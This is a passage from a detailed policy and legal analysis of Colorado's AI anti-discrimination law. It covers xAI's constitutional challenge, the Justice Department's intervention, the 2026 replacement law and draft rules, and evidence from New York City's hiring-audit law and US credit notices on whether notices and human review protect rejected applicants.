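Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, courts are more lenient about required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. xAI argues that this leniency applies only to misleading advertising. It also argues that these disclosures are controversial, because researchers disagree about how to measure bias and have proposed dozens of methods. The company also cites *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision by the same federal court, as support for applying the strictest test to required statements about a product's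 risks.

xAI suggested that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. That might work for the public version of Grok. It would work less well for a version that one employer had customized with its own hiring records, which the state would never see.

#### Interstate commerce

The Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI could therefore face liability if a clinic in another state used Grok in a decision about a visiting Coloradan, even though the company is based in California and has no offices in Colorado. xAI argues that a state can't directly regulate transactions that take place entirely outside its borders. It also claims, under the Supreme Court's *Pike* decision, that the Act's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits.

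xAI is right that nothing in the Act required the decision to happen in Colorado. It went too far in writing that the Act applied however unforeseeable the discrimination was, because a developer's duty covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks from intended and contracted uses.

On the law's benefits, xAI objected that lawmakers had cited no evidence that AI systems cause discrimination. But its complaint describes some relevant evidence. Researchers at Anthropic had tested an early version of its Claude model in simulated decisions and found that it sometimes favored people who were not male or not white.

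#### Vagueness

xAI asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also complained that the Act didn't define "reasonable care". That part of the claim looks weak, since courts have long applied the same standard to drivers and doctors. "Substantial factor" is a better target. Colorado's own task force had listed the definition among its firm disagreements.

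#### Equal protection

xAI's last claim was that the Act itself discriminated, because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to the company, a developer could either keep its model neutral and risk penalties or build one to promote diversity and be safe.

This overstates the exemption, which covered only systems used for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. It might have covered software that advertises a job more widely, but it would not have covered software that decides which applicant gets the job.

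### The Justice Department's intervention

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department moved to join the case, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the motion the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. Bloomberg Government (*Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026) called this the administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power over AI.

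The Justice Department joined only the equal protection claim. Like xAI, it attacked the diversity exemption, but it also argued that the duty to prevent unintended disparities was itself discriminatory. In its view, a company that had to watch for disparities would adjust its system by race and sex until they disappeared, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (complaint quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, said in the department's announcement that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal" (Justice Department, 2026).

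Lawmakers could have met the objection to the exemption by deleting one clause, but the department's argument about disparities would also threaten ordinary disparate-impact rules in hiring and housing. If a state can't require companies to avoid unintended disparities in software, it is hard to see why it could require them to avoid the same disparities in a written test.

### The agreement not to enforce

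Colorado has never answered these arguments in court. Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, called Weiser "a defendant who stopped defending". Weiser didn't oppose the intervention, and on the day it happened he joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case. They pointed out that lawmakers might soon replace the Act.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on April 27. It made some practical sense, because the state would otherwise have paid to defend a law that it expected to repeal. But Weiser also agreed to limits on enforcing any replacement passed in the same session, so the order covered the 2026 law before anyone had introduced it as a bill. Under the order, he can't start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations of either law that happen before the fourteenth day after the court rules on xAI's request for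 a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.

Published accounts differ on the order's terms. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described a promise not to enforce the Act against xAI, but the order does not limit the promise to xAI and appears to protect every company. Bloomberg Government reported that xAI would have to file its request within 28 days of either final rules or a replacement law. In the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the order, the 28 days run only from the final adoption of rules, including rules under a replacement law.

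The rules were still in draft on October 26, when Crenshaw commented on them for the US Chamber of Commerce. As of mid-November, the only new filing on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal.

The delay could matter to the renter whose landlord rejected her in March 2027. If the attorney general adopted final rules on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12 to file its request. If it filed that day and the court took three months to rule, the attorney general could never punish violations that occurred through April 26. Those would include the landlord's failure to explain the March rejection, even though his duties under the 2026 law would begin on January 1. The renter could still sue for discrimination, because the order restricts only the attorney general's enforcement of the AI law.

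### The July proposal and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration's July 2026 proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Colorado had already repealed that law.

The proposal probably came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Trump's December order had told the commission to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. Arnold & Porter's 2026 article on the new Colorado law is titled *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*.

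The theory is that a company would deceive its customers by altering an accurate output to satisfy a state. That theory seems weak for most of what the 2024 Act covered. An employer who asks for a hiring score adjusted to avoid bias, and knows how the developer adjusted it, hasn't been deceived. An FTC policy statement also wouldn't bind a court, which would have to decide whether Congress meant the ban on deception to override state discrimination rules.

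Congress could decide whether federal law overrides state AI rules, but it hasn't. The White House called for a national law in a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the affected laws as those on AI development. If that is right, a Colorado landlord who uses AI but doesn't develop it would still have to send notices. The requirement that developers give their customers documentation would be more at risk.

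A Senate draft looked broader. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Senators were considering a federal duty of care four months after Colorado had repealed its own, although the federal version seems to focus more on dangerous models than on biased hiring.

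These were two of many efforts. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. In early December, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected state laws to keep differing but thought the Democrats' midterm victory could lead to a federal standard.

### Whether Washington shaped the draft

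The December order was the only federal pressure that came early enough to affect the working group's draft. The group released the draft on March 17, 2026, three days before the White House published its framework and more than three weeks before xAI sued.

By then, most of the main changes had already been proposed. Business groups had asked for nearly all of them in December 2024. Rodriguez and Titone had dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments from their own bill in August 2025, and Polis had convened the working group two months before Trump signed the order. xAI later drew part of the federal case from Colorado officials, quoting Polis's 2024 complaint about unintended effects and Weiser's remark that the Act was "really problematic".

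The order may still have had some influence. Lawmakers noticed it, and their staff covered it in a brief, the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions a January 2026 webinar on the order's implications for state legislators. The threat to federal funds gave consumer groups a reason to accept a weaker law, and Rodriguez cited the administration's different direction on AI when he explained the bill. The group met in private, so outsiders can't rule out that the order changed a vote.

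After the lawsuit, when federal pressure was greatest, lawmakers shortened the cure period and strengthened the rules on notices and human review. This suggests that the pressure was not decisive, or the text should have become weaker.

Deadlock within Colorado explains the draft's contents better than federal pressure does. The sides couldn't agree on the duty of care in 2024 or on joint liability in 2025, and the draft left out both. The lawsuit and the pause in enforcement probably mattered more to the bill's passage than to its contents.

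### Which objections the rewrite answers

Cole wrote that the constitutional questions would "shift to the new law", although the working group had removed the main provisions the suit challenged. How much of the suit remains depends on the claim.

| xAI's claim | Main target in the 2024 Act | What remained in the March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech: Grok's answers | Duty of care | Existing discrimination law |
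| Free speech: disclosures | Statements about bias and how the company reduced it | Shorter documentation for deployers |
| Regulation outside Colorado | Coverage of residents wherever they are | The same coverage, with lighter duties |
| Burden on commerce | Cost of changing and documenting models | Cost of documentation, updates and records |
| Vagueness | "Algorithmic discrimination", "substantial factor" | "Materially influences", "known harmful or inappropriate uses" |
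| Equal protection | Duty of care and diversity exemption | Neither |

The Justice Department has the least left to argue, because the working group removed both provisions it attacked. It could still object that developers may be liable for disparate impact under Colorado's existing discrimination law. But xAI would have trouble making that objection, because it told the court that existing laws were the better way to fight discrimination.

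The disclosure claim still applies to the draft, but it is weaker. Cole listed the developer disclosures among the provisions that the draft removed, but developers would still have to describe their tools' training data, limitations and known risks to deployers. Much of this is ordinary product information, which a court could more easily call factual than a statement about fairness. The phrase "known harmful or inappropriate uses" is more open to challenge. xAI had objected that the 2024 Act left it undefined, and the working group kept the phrase.

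xAI would also have to show that the new duties apply to it. They cover only tools offered for consequential decisions, so the company might avoid them for the public version of Grok. It told the court, however, that businesses already use Grok for such decisions and that it is pursuing customers in lending, insurance and housing. If it sells Grok for those purposes, it would probably be covered and could challenge the law.

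The objection to fifty different sets of state rules also remains, since even a mild Colorado law gives companies another set to follow. Colorado could meet that objection only by repealing the 2024 Act without replacing it, or by copying rules that other states already had.

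## From proposal to law and regulations

Senator Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026, six weeks after the working group released its draft, and Polis signed it on May 14. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official history of the bill, shows hardly any opposition. The Senate passed the bill 34–1 on May 7. Two House committees cleared it the next day, and the House passed it 57–6 on May 9. Because the House had amended the bill, the Senate voted again on May 12, with the same result.

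Lawmakers changed little during those two weeks. The bill that the Colorado General Assembly printed on the first day already included the shorter cure period, the 2030 end date for that period, and the duty to provide human review. So most of the changes to the proposal came before the first public hearing.

The Senate set a start date of January 1, 2027. It also restored the working group's phrase "existing law" in the liability provisions, where Rodriguez's bill had "other law". The wording could matter if Colorado ever allows joint and several liability in discrimination cases, because a developer could argue that "existing law" means the law as it stood in 2026.

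The Senate also added $46,190 for the attorney general's office for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that the office will need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is two days of work a week to write the rules and handle the first six months of enforcement.

### What changed from the proposal

| Subject | The March 2026 proposal | The 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Cure period | 90 days, with no end date | 60 days, until January 1, 2030, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible |
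| General notice | When the company uses the tool | Before the company uses the tool |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | If the company used a covered tool | If the tool materially influenced the decision |
| Human review | A person may request it | The company must provide an opportunity for it, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Correcting data | After any covered decision; unclear for workers and job applicants | Only after an adverse outcome; clearly includes workers and job applicants |
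| Rules the attorney general must write | On explanations | On explanations, corrections and human review |
| Reports to lawmakers on enforcement | None | Every January from 2028 |

Some of these changes help consumers, some help companies, and the cure provisions help both. Under the enacted text from the Colorado General Assembly, the attorney general has to offer a cure period only if he thinks the company can fix the violation. For example, a landlord who forgot to send explanations can still send them, but one who used a screening tool without telling applicants beforehand can't fix that afterward, so the attorney general could probably sue him without first offering a cure period.

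The 2026 law seems to protect a company that fixes a violation more than the working group's proposal did. Under the proposal, the attorney general could still ask a court for an order to prevent future violations, even after a fix. The 2026 law lets him sue if the company "fails to cure", which suggests that he can't sue if it succeeds. The law also drops the proposal's requirement that the company describe the fix in writing.

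Lawmakers put the reporting duty in the same subsection as the right to cure, and the whole subsection expires on January 1, 2030. The attorney general therefore has to report only twice, in January 2028 and January 2029. The first report may contain little because the court order in the xAI case could keep him from enforcing the law for part of 2027.

The law narrowed the duty to explain decisions. A job applicant's ranking might help her get an interview, after which the interviewers choose someone they like better. Under the proposal, she would probably have received an explanation, because the employer "used" a covered tool. Under the law, the employer can argue that the tool didn't influence the final decision and send her nothing. Companies also have to reveal less about the data. The proposal required them to share what they reasonably knew, while the law requires only what they can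 provide with the developer's information.

The fraud exclusion also changed. The working group's proposal excluded fraud-prevention technology but still covered facial recognition, unless its sole purpose was to confirm a person's identity. The 2026 law applies its limit on facial recognition only to technology for complying with economic sanctions. A bank that used facial recognition to flag loan applicants as suspected fraudsters could now argue that the law doesn't cover that use. Lawmakers may not have intended this, since they were splitting one long exclusion into three.

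The health care exemption changed in several ways:

- A health care provider now qualifies only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so an online clinic based in Texas has the full set of duties toward its Colorado patients.
- The exemption no longer extends to the section on liability for discrimination, so a court could apply that section's division of fault to a hospital and its software vendor.
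- Medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees are now exempt.
- A hospital that explains a refusal of financial aid afterward has thirty days to do it. The proposal had no deadline.

### Whether the 2024 Act was ever in force

The 2024 Act's duties were due to begin on June 30, 2026, and published accounts disagree about whether they did. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reported that the new law had repealed the Act on May 14. A day earlier, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) had said readers would soon have a right to appeal decisions made by AI. Zweifel-Keegan later called the Act "never implemented".

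Tech Times was right about the date. The 2026 law repeals the 2024 Act, but the repeal and most of the new law take effect on January 1, 2027, and the new law did not postpone the old duties. The 2024 Act has therefore formally been in force since June 30 and will remain so until the end of the year. The confusion is understandable because the General Assembly's page for the bill lists May 14 as its effective date, which is correct only for a few provisions, mainly on rulemaking and funding.

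Tech Times was wrong to call June 30 an "enforcement deadline", though. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and he had agreed in April not to. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. A landlord who skipped his impact assessment in September technically broke the law, but the court order keeps the attorney general from pursuing him, so Zweifel-Keegan's description is fair in that sense.

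The gap seems to be a side effect of how lawmakers set the start date. Rodriguez's original bill had no start date, so as soon as Polis signed it, it would have repealed the 2024 Act and required companies to give people notices and explanations, with no time to prepare. The Senate's May 6 version solved this by delaying nearly everything, including the repeal. The working group's draft would have left the same gap. Lawmakers could have avoided it by repealing the old duties at once and delaying only the new ones.

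The attorney general's office has treated at least the rulemaking section of the 2024 Act as current law. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) cited that section as authority for new rules.

It may have needed that section because of an apparent numbering mistake. Lawmakers meant to let the attorney general start on the rules right away, so they made three subsections of the new law effective on signing. Two of them require rules on explanations and consumer rights. The third, subsection 6-1-1706(6), is about adding parties to a lawsuit. The power to clarify "materially influence" is in subsection (5), which doesn't take effect until January 1. In the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft, that power was in subsection (6), so someone probably copied the old number.

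A company could argue that the attorney general had no power in 2026 to adopt the rule on "materially influence". The argument would probably fail because, besides the 2024 Act, the department cited its general power to make rules under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which doesn't depend on either AI law.

### The draft rules

The attorney general's office collected informal comments from June 15 to July 13, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). The office published a first draft on August 11 and planned to circulate a revision by September 23, but the revision is dated October 6. The public hearing followed on October 26.

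The rules also cover House Bill 26-1263, a separate chatbot law that Polis signed in May. That law requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI, which restores part of a duty from the 2024 Act that the working group had dropped.

#### What a rejected person would learn

The 2026 law requires a company to describe an adverse decision and the tool's role in it. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require much more. The company would have to disclose

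- the principal reasons for the decision, in specific terms (a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough)
- the person's score, if it was one of those reasons, and the personal data behind it
- anything the tool inferred about the person that was one of the reasons, such as their socioeconomic status, and the data behind the inference
- any fact that led to an automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580
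- what was missing, if the person lost out because of incomplete information.

This would restore the "principal reasons" that companies had to give under the 2024 Act. It would also give Rodriguez most of what he wanted when he said people deserve to know the criteria behind a decision. The statute lets the attorney general set standards for describing a tool's role, but a company could argue that a tool's role differs from the reasons for a decision.

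Under the August draft, a company would also break the law if it couldn't accurately explain why the tool had influenced the decision, so an employer could hardly use a ranking tool whose results nobody could explain. Most employers would depend on the developer for this explanation, but the draft's requirement for developers is weaker. They "should" include instructions for finding the main factors behind an output, "as appropriate". If the instructions were poor, the employer would be unable to explain its decisions and would therefore break the law.

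Many tools combine the work of several companies. The draft defines a "midstream developer" as a company that builds another firm's covered tool into its own product, and would require it to get the original developer's documentation and pass it on. This requirement might not achieve much when the original tool is a general language model, because the model's maker doesn't have to provide documentation unless it offered the model for consequential decisions.

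#### An exception that could affect many renters

The August draft would let some companies leave out the reasons. A company that has to send someone a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act could use the same notice for Colorado, adding only an explanation of the person's rights and a way to get more information about the tool and the data. In one of the department's examples, an employer does this for 77 of 87 job applicants.

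In the earlier example, a landlord rejects a renter in March 2027 because her score is 540 and his minimum is 600. The screening firm had confused her with someone who was evicted. Under the draft's ordinary rules, the landlord would have to tell her the score, the cutoff and the rental history behind the score. But tenant-screening reports are generally consumer reports under the federal law, so he could probably use the exception and leave all of this out. The statute's provision on combined notices is narrower because it applies only to creditors, and only if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

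She would still be better off than under the proposal. The landlord's letter would have to include a link that immediately showed her the types of data the tool used and the name of each source. She could learn on April 2 that the tool used eviction records and which database they came from, while under the proposal she might have waited until mid-May.

In comments on the October draft, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to requiring companies to name every source of personal data. The statute requires them to disclose "types, categories, and sources of personal data". Crenshaw argued that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source, so categories of sources should be enough. This is a weak reading, because "categories" refers to categories of data, and sources are a separate item. He had a stronger practical objection, which was that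 the draft would presume a company knows where its vendor and the vendor's own suppliers got the data. A small landlord often has no way to find that out.

Crenshaw also opposed treating a person's final score as personal data that a company must hand over on request. He warned that people could use scores to work out how a model operates and then commit fraud. One renter's score reveals very little about a model, but a group that collected thousands might learn something.

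#### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

In August, the department asked the public how large a role an output must play to count as more than *de minimis*. By October it had chosen the higher of two thresholds, a substantial factor, and Crenshaw supported the choice. According to his comments, the definition now depends on whether something played a "significantly larger role" in the decision, and it takes into account whether a person with authority and knowledge of the subject independently reviewed the relevant information.

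This moves Colorado closer to California's narrower rules. It also gives the technology industry part of what it asked for in July, when CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) called for a tighter test.

The department kept a presumption in the other direction, that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". The October draft lets a company rebut this presumption with evidence that it reviewed substantial information independently, or that it applied a fixed cutoff consistently. For example, a landlord who always requires income of three times the rent could presumably show that an applicant who earned less would have been rejected whatever her score was. A cutoff for the score itself presumably wouldn't help him, because the score would then have decided the outcome.

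Crenshaw complained that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". Suppose a careful manager reads 100 rental applications and also looks at each score. If she and the software agree on 90 of them, the department would presume that the software influenced all 90 decisions, even if she would have made the same decisions without it. The more accurate the software is, the more often this will happen.

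He is right about the logic, but leaving out the presumption also causes a problem. Only the manager knows how much attention she paid to the score, so the attorney general would have to disprove her account of her own thinking. With the presumption, she has to either keep some notes on why she rejected people or send them the explanation. That seems a small burden for a company that wants to use the scores and avoid the law's duties.

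#### Human review

In its August statement, the department promised factors for judging when a human review is commercially reasonable and standards for when it is meaningful. According to the law firm Ogletree, the August draft would strengthen the reviewer's independence and authority to override the tool. This could close a gap in the statute, which lets a company send a review request back to the person who made the original decision.

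Crenshaw thought the October draft was too prescriptive. He wrote that the statute requires "only" a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. His summary leaves out the rest of the statute's definition, such as the duty to consider primary evidence, so the attorney general has more room to regulate the quality of reviews than he suggests. A company could still fairly object to any requirement that goes beyond the definition.

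#### EPIC's objections

Consumer groups thought the October draft was too weak. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments that called the rules a positive step but warned that companies could use some of them to evade their duties. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified at the hearing that many of the rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The exception for federal credit-report notices could have that effect, at least as the department wrote it in August. It would apply to many of the landlords and employers who buy reports from screening companies. The people they reject may most need to know the reasons, because errors in those reports are hard to see from outside.

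EPIC and the Chamber agree that the details of these rules matter a great deal. The legislature left the content of the explanations and the meaning of "commercially reasonable" largely to the attorney general, so a future attorney general could weaken or strengthen both without a new law.

### How much time companies will have

At the October 26 hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply and raised concerns about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules were published. It also asked for a cost analysis of the rules, which it said the department had not provided.

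The department kept the January 1 start date. In a cover letter to the October draft, it said that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind anyone or define an egregious violation. A future attorney general could ignore it, but the order in the xAI case gives companies firmer protection for now.

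The department does not appear to have adopted final rules as of early December. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt them by January 1, but the duties of developers and deployers begin that day whether or not he does. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* told clients that the new law takes effect on January 1 "provided" he finishes the rules by then, a condition that is not in the statute. If he is late, a landlord will have only the statute as a guide when explaining rejections, and a short description of the tool's role might be enough.

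## Whether notice and human review protect people as well as prevention

Consumer and labor groups wanted companies to look for discrimination before using a tool, because a rejected person sees only her own case and can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions. The opposing view is that compulsory assessments become paperwork, while notice and human review help the person who got a bad decision.

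Prevention works only if companies look honestly for bias in their tools and fix what they find. Notice and review depend on people acting on the letters they get, and on reviewers correcting a biased tool instead of following it.

### What a rejected applicant can't see

Suppose an employer uses a ranking tool on 2,000 job applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. The tool advances 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, so it rejects 700 people from the first and 800 from the second. The employer sends all 1,500 the same letter, explaining that it used an automated ranking and that they ranked too low for an interview. The letter is true, but applicants can't tell from it that the two groups advanced at different rates.

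An investigator with the totals would notice it at once. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain the usual calculation in *Auditing the Audits*. It divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group to get the impact ratio, which here is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer could still defend the ranking as necessary for the job.

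If the tool had also advanced 30 percent of the second group, another 100 of that group's members would have gotten through. So about one in eight of the 800 people it rejected from that group lost out because of the gap. The rest would have been rejected anyway, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether the gap was the reason for her rejection.

Comparing results wouldn't help applicants much. If ten people from each group did so, the second group would do at least as well as the first about 40 percent of the time by chance. A comparison needs roughly 290 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A landlord with forty applicants a year couldn't find the gap in his own records either. The screening company that sells him the scores could, which supports Attorney General Weiser's 2025 argument that impact assessments belong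 with developers, if anywhere.

Under the proposal, the information needed to find the gap would be scattered.

| Information | Who would probably have it | Must they keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who advanced and who didn't | The deployer | Not expressly |
| Scores, rankings and cutoffs | The deployer, and often the developer | Not expressly |
| Each applicant's race, sex and age | The deployer, if it asked | No |
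| Evidence that the ranking predicts good work | Either company, if it ever checked | No |
| Results from other customers | The developer | No |

The compliance records that the proposal requires might not include selection rates. A rejected applicant would have her letter and could ask for her own data. She would have to sue to get the company's other records, and the attorney general would have to investigate to get them, but neither could get records that the company never made.

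Information about race and sex is often missing for a good reason. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, report that Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 and hid names and photos from its recruiters so that recruiters couldn't take them into account. To measure bias afterward, the researchers had to guess each person's gender from a first name. In their tests, they could make a guess for 94.5 percent of people, with very few errors. Guessing race from a name is harder, and a first name reveals little about a disability.

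### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest test of mandatory checks. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race, and the employer must post a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool. The law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

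Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so this comparison exaggerates the shortfall, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. As a result, when an employer posts no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law didn't apply. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, summarized by Gerchick and colleagues, called this "null compliance."

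The city wasn't finding out about potential violations either. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The failings included inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits for employers. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's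 recommendations.

This record is bad for notices as well as audits. Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports and just 13 of the notices the same law requires. Colorado's proposal has the same weakness, although its wider definition gives companies fewer excuses. The attorney general will also have little extra staff time to look for violations in the first year.

#### What the audits contained

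Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of the audits employers published contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Because each audit compares many groups and a small group can fall below 0.8 by chance, the figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. But rejection letters would not have revealed any of these gaps.

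The audits were often poor. In 83 percent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was recorded for. The researchers calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data had belonged to whichever group was being measured. On the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

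The law allows audits to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the scores of imaginary applicants with a random number function. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains none of its own decisions, even if it sets a much higher cutoff than the other employers.

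These findings support the complaint that audits become paperwork. There is also no good evidence that a bad result led an employer to change its tool. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another the next year, and many audits didn't identify the version of the tool, so the researchers couldn't tell whether changes in the ratios came from changes in the software.

The 2024 Colorado Act might have worked better or worse than New York's Local Law 144. The Act required no test or outside auditor, so a perfunctory impact assessment would have been even easier to produce than a perfunctory audit in New York. But if a company had found a ratio of 0.67 and done nothing, the attorney general would have had a reason to sue under the Act's duty of care, whereas Local Law 144 lets an employer publish the number and do nothing more. Nobody appears to have measured whether compulsory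 impact assessments reduce discrimination, and there will be no evidence from Colorado because the attorney general never enforced the Act.

### What fifty years of credit notices have done

Lenders in the US have had to explain refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that a lender must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. Otherwise it could cite something innocuous, such as a short credit history, when the real reason was the applicant's race. The March 2026 proposal requires less. A company only has to describe the decision and the tool's role in it, so credit notices are a favorable test of what the proposal's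 letters could do.

#### Finding mistakes

Notices seem to get people to check their records. A lender that refuses someone a loan because of a credit report must tell her she can have a free copy. People with low scores check their reports more often than others, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues report on credit report disputes* (2021) gives these notices as a likely reason. People with low scores are also more likely to have errors in their reports, so the notices reach many of those who need them.

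It is harder to tell how many people go on to dispute an error. *Consumer Credit Trends*, a report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, covers disputes in the bureau's own panel of credit records. The bureau found that people with disputes were generally younger than others, had lower credit scores, and more often lived in areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Disputes appeared on 0.8 percent of car loan accounts in majority-white areas and 2.8 percent in majority-Black areas.

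These low percentages are shares of all accounts, most of which presumably contain no errors, so they don't show what share of people with an error complained about it. The difference between the two kinds of area could come from more errors, more refusals, or both.

The response in Colorado would probably be weaker outside credit. A borrower who is refused credit gets a free report from a company that already has a system for disputes. A job applicant rejected by a ranking tool would first have to ask the employer for her data, and the proposal sets no clear deadline for the employer to send it.

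#### Challenging the decision

An accurate notice can also be of little use. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites critics who find that credit notices rarely give people anything to act on. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) supports this criticism with tests on consumer finance data. It found that the standard methods for identifying the most important factors in a refusal can highlight factors that the applicant can't change, or ones that wouldn't get her the loan if she changed them.

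Advice on how to qualify next time assumes that the decision was right, so it doesn't address the problem of a person who thinks it was wrong. A renter who learns that she needed $300 more in monthly income can look for a cheaper apartment, but the explanation gives her no evidence that the landlord treated her unfairly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that several common types of explanation can expose a tool's errors in cases similar to hers but don't give sufficient grounds for overturning the decision in her own case.

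She would do better with evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats the lack of a reason as only one of five ways a challenge can fail, and finds that access to evidence was strongly associated with success among observable cases. That might be partly because people with strong cases work harder to get evidence. Still, the finding suggests that the right to request data, which people must choose to use under the proposal, could matter more than the letter every rejected person gets.

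#### Changing what lenders do

The strongest evidence for notices is their effect on lenders, rather than on the people who read them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* concludes that the duty to explain has "strongly shaped" how lenders use algorithms. A good notice rule is therefore also a form of prevention, because a lender that must give accurate reasons has trouble using a model it can't explain and has to think about this before it refuses anyone.

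The proposal would have little of this effect, because an employer can truthfully write "our software ranked you 212th" about any model, even one it can't explain. The attorney general's August 2026 draft, which requires accurate explanations, comes much closer to the credit rules. But an explainable model can still be biased. A lender can explain exactly how it counted an applicant's years at her current address without noticing that this factor disadvantages one group more than another.

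### Whether reviewers correct a biased tool

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people choose job candidates when biased software advises them. The researchers, from the University of Washington and Indiana University, analyzed 1,526 decisions by 528 participants recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard answers from participants who weren't paying attention.

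Without advice, participants showed no significant preference by race. The researchers then added recommendations from a simulated AI system.

| Recommendations | Participants who chose more white than nonwhite candidates |
|---|---|
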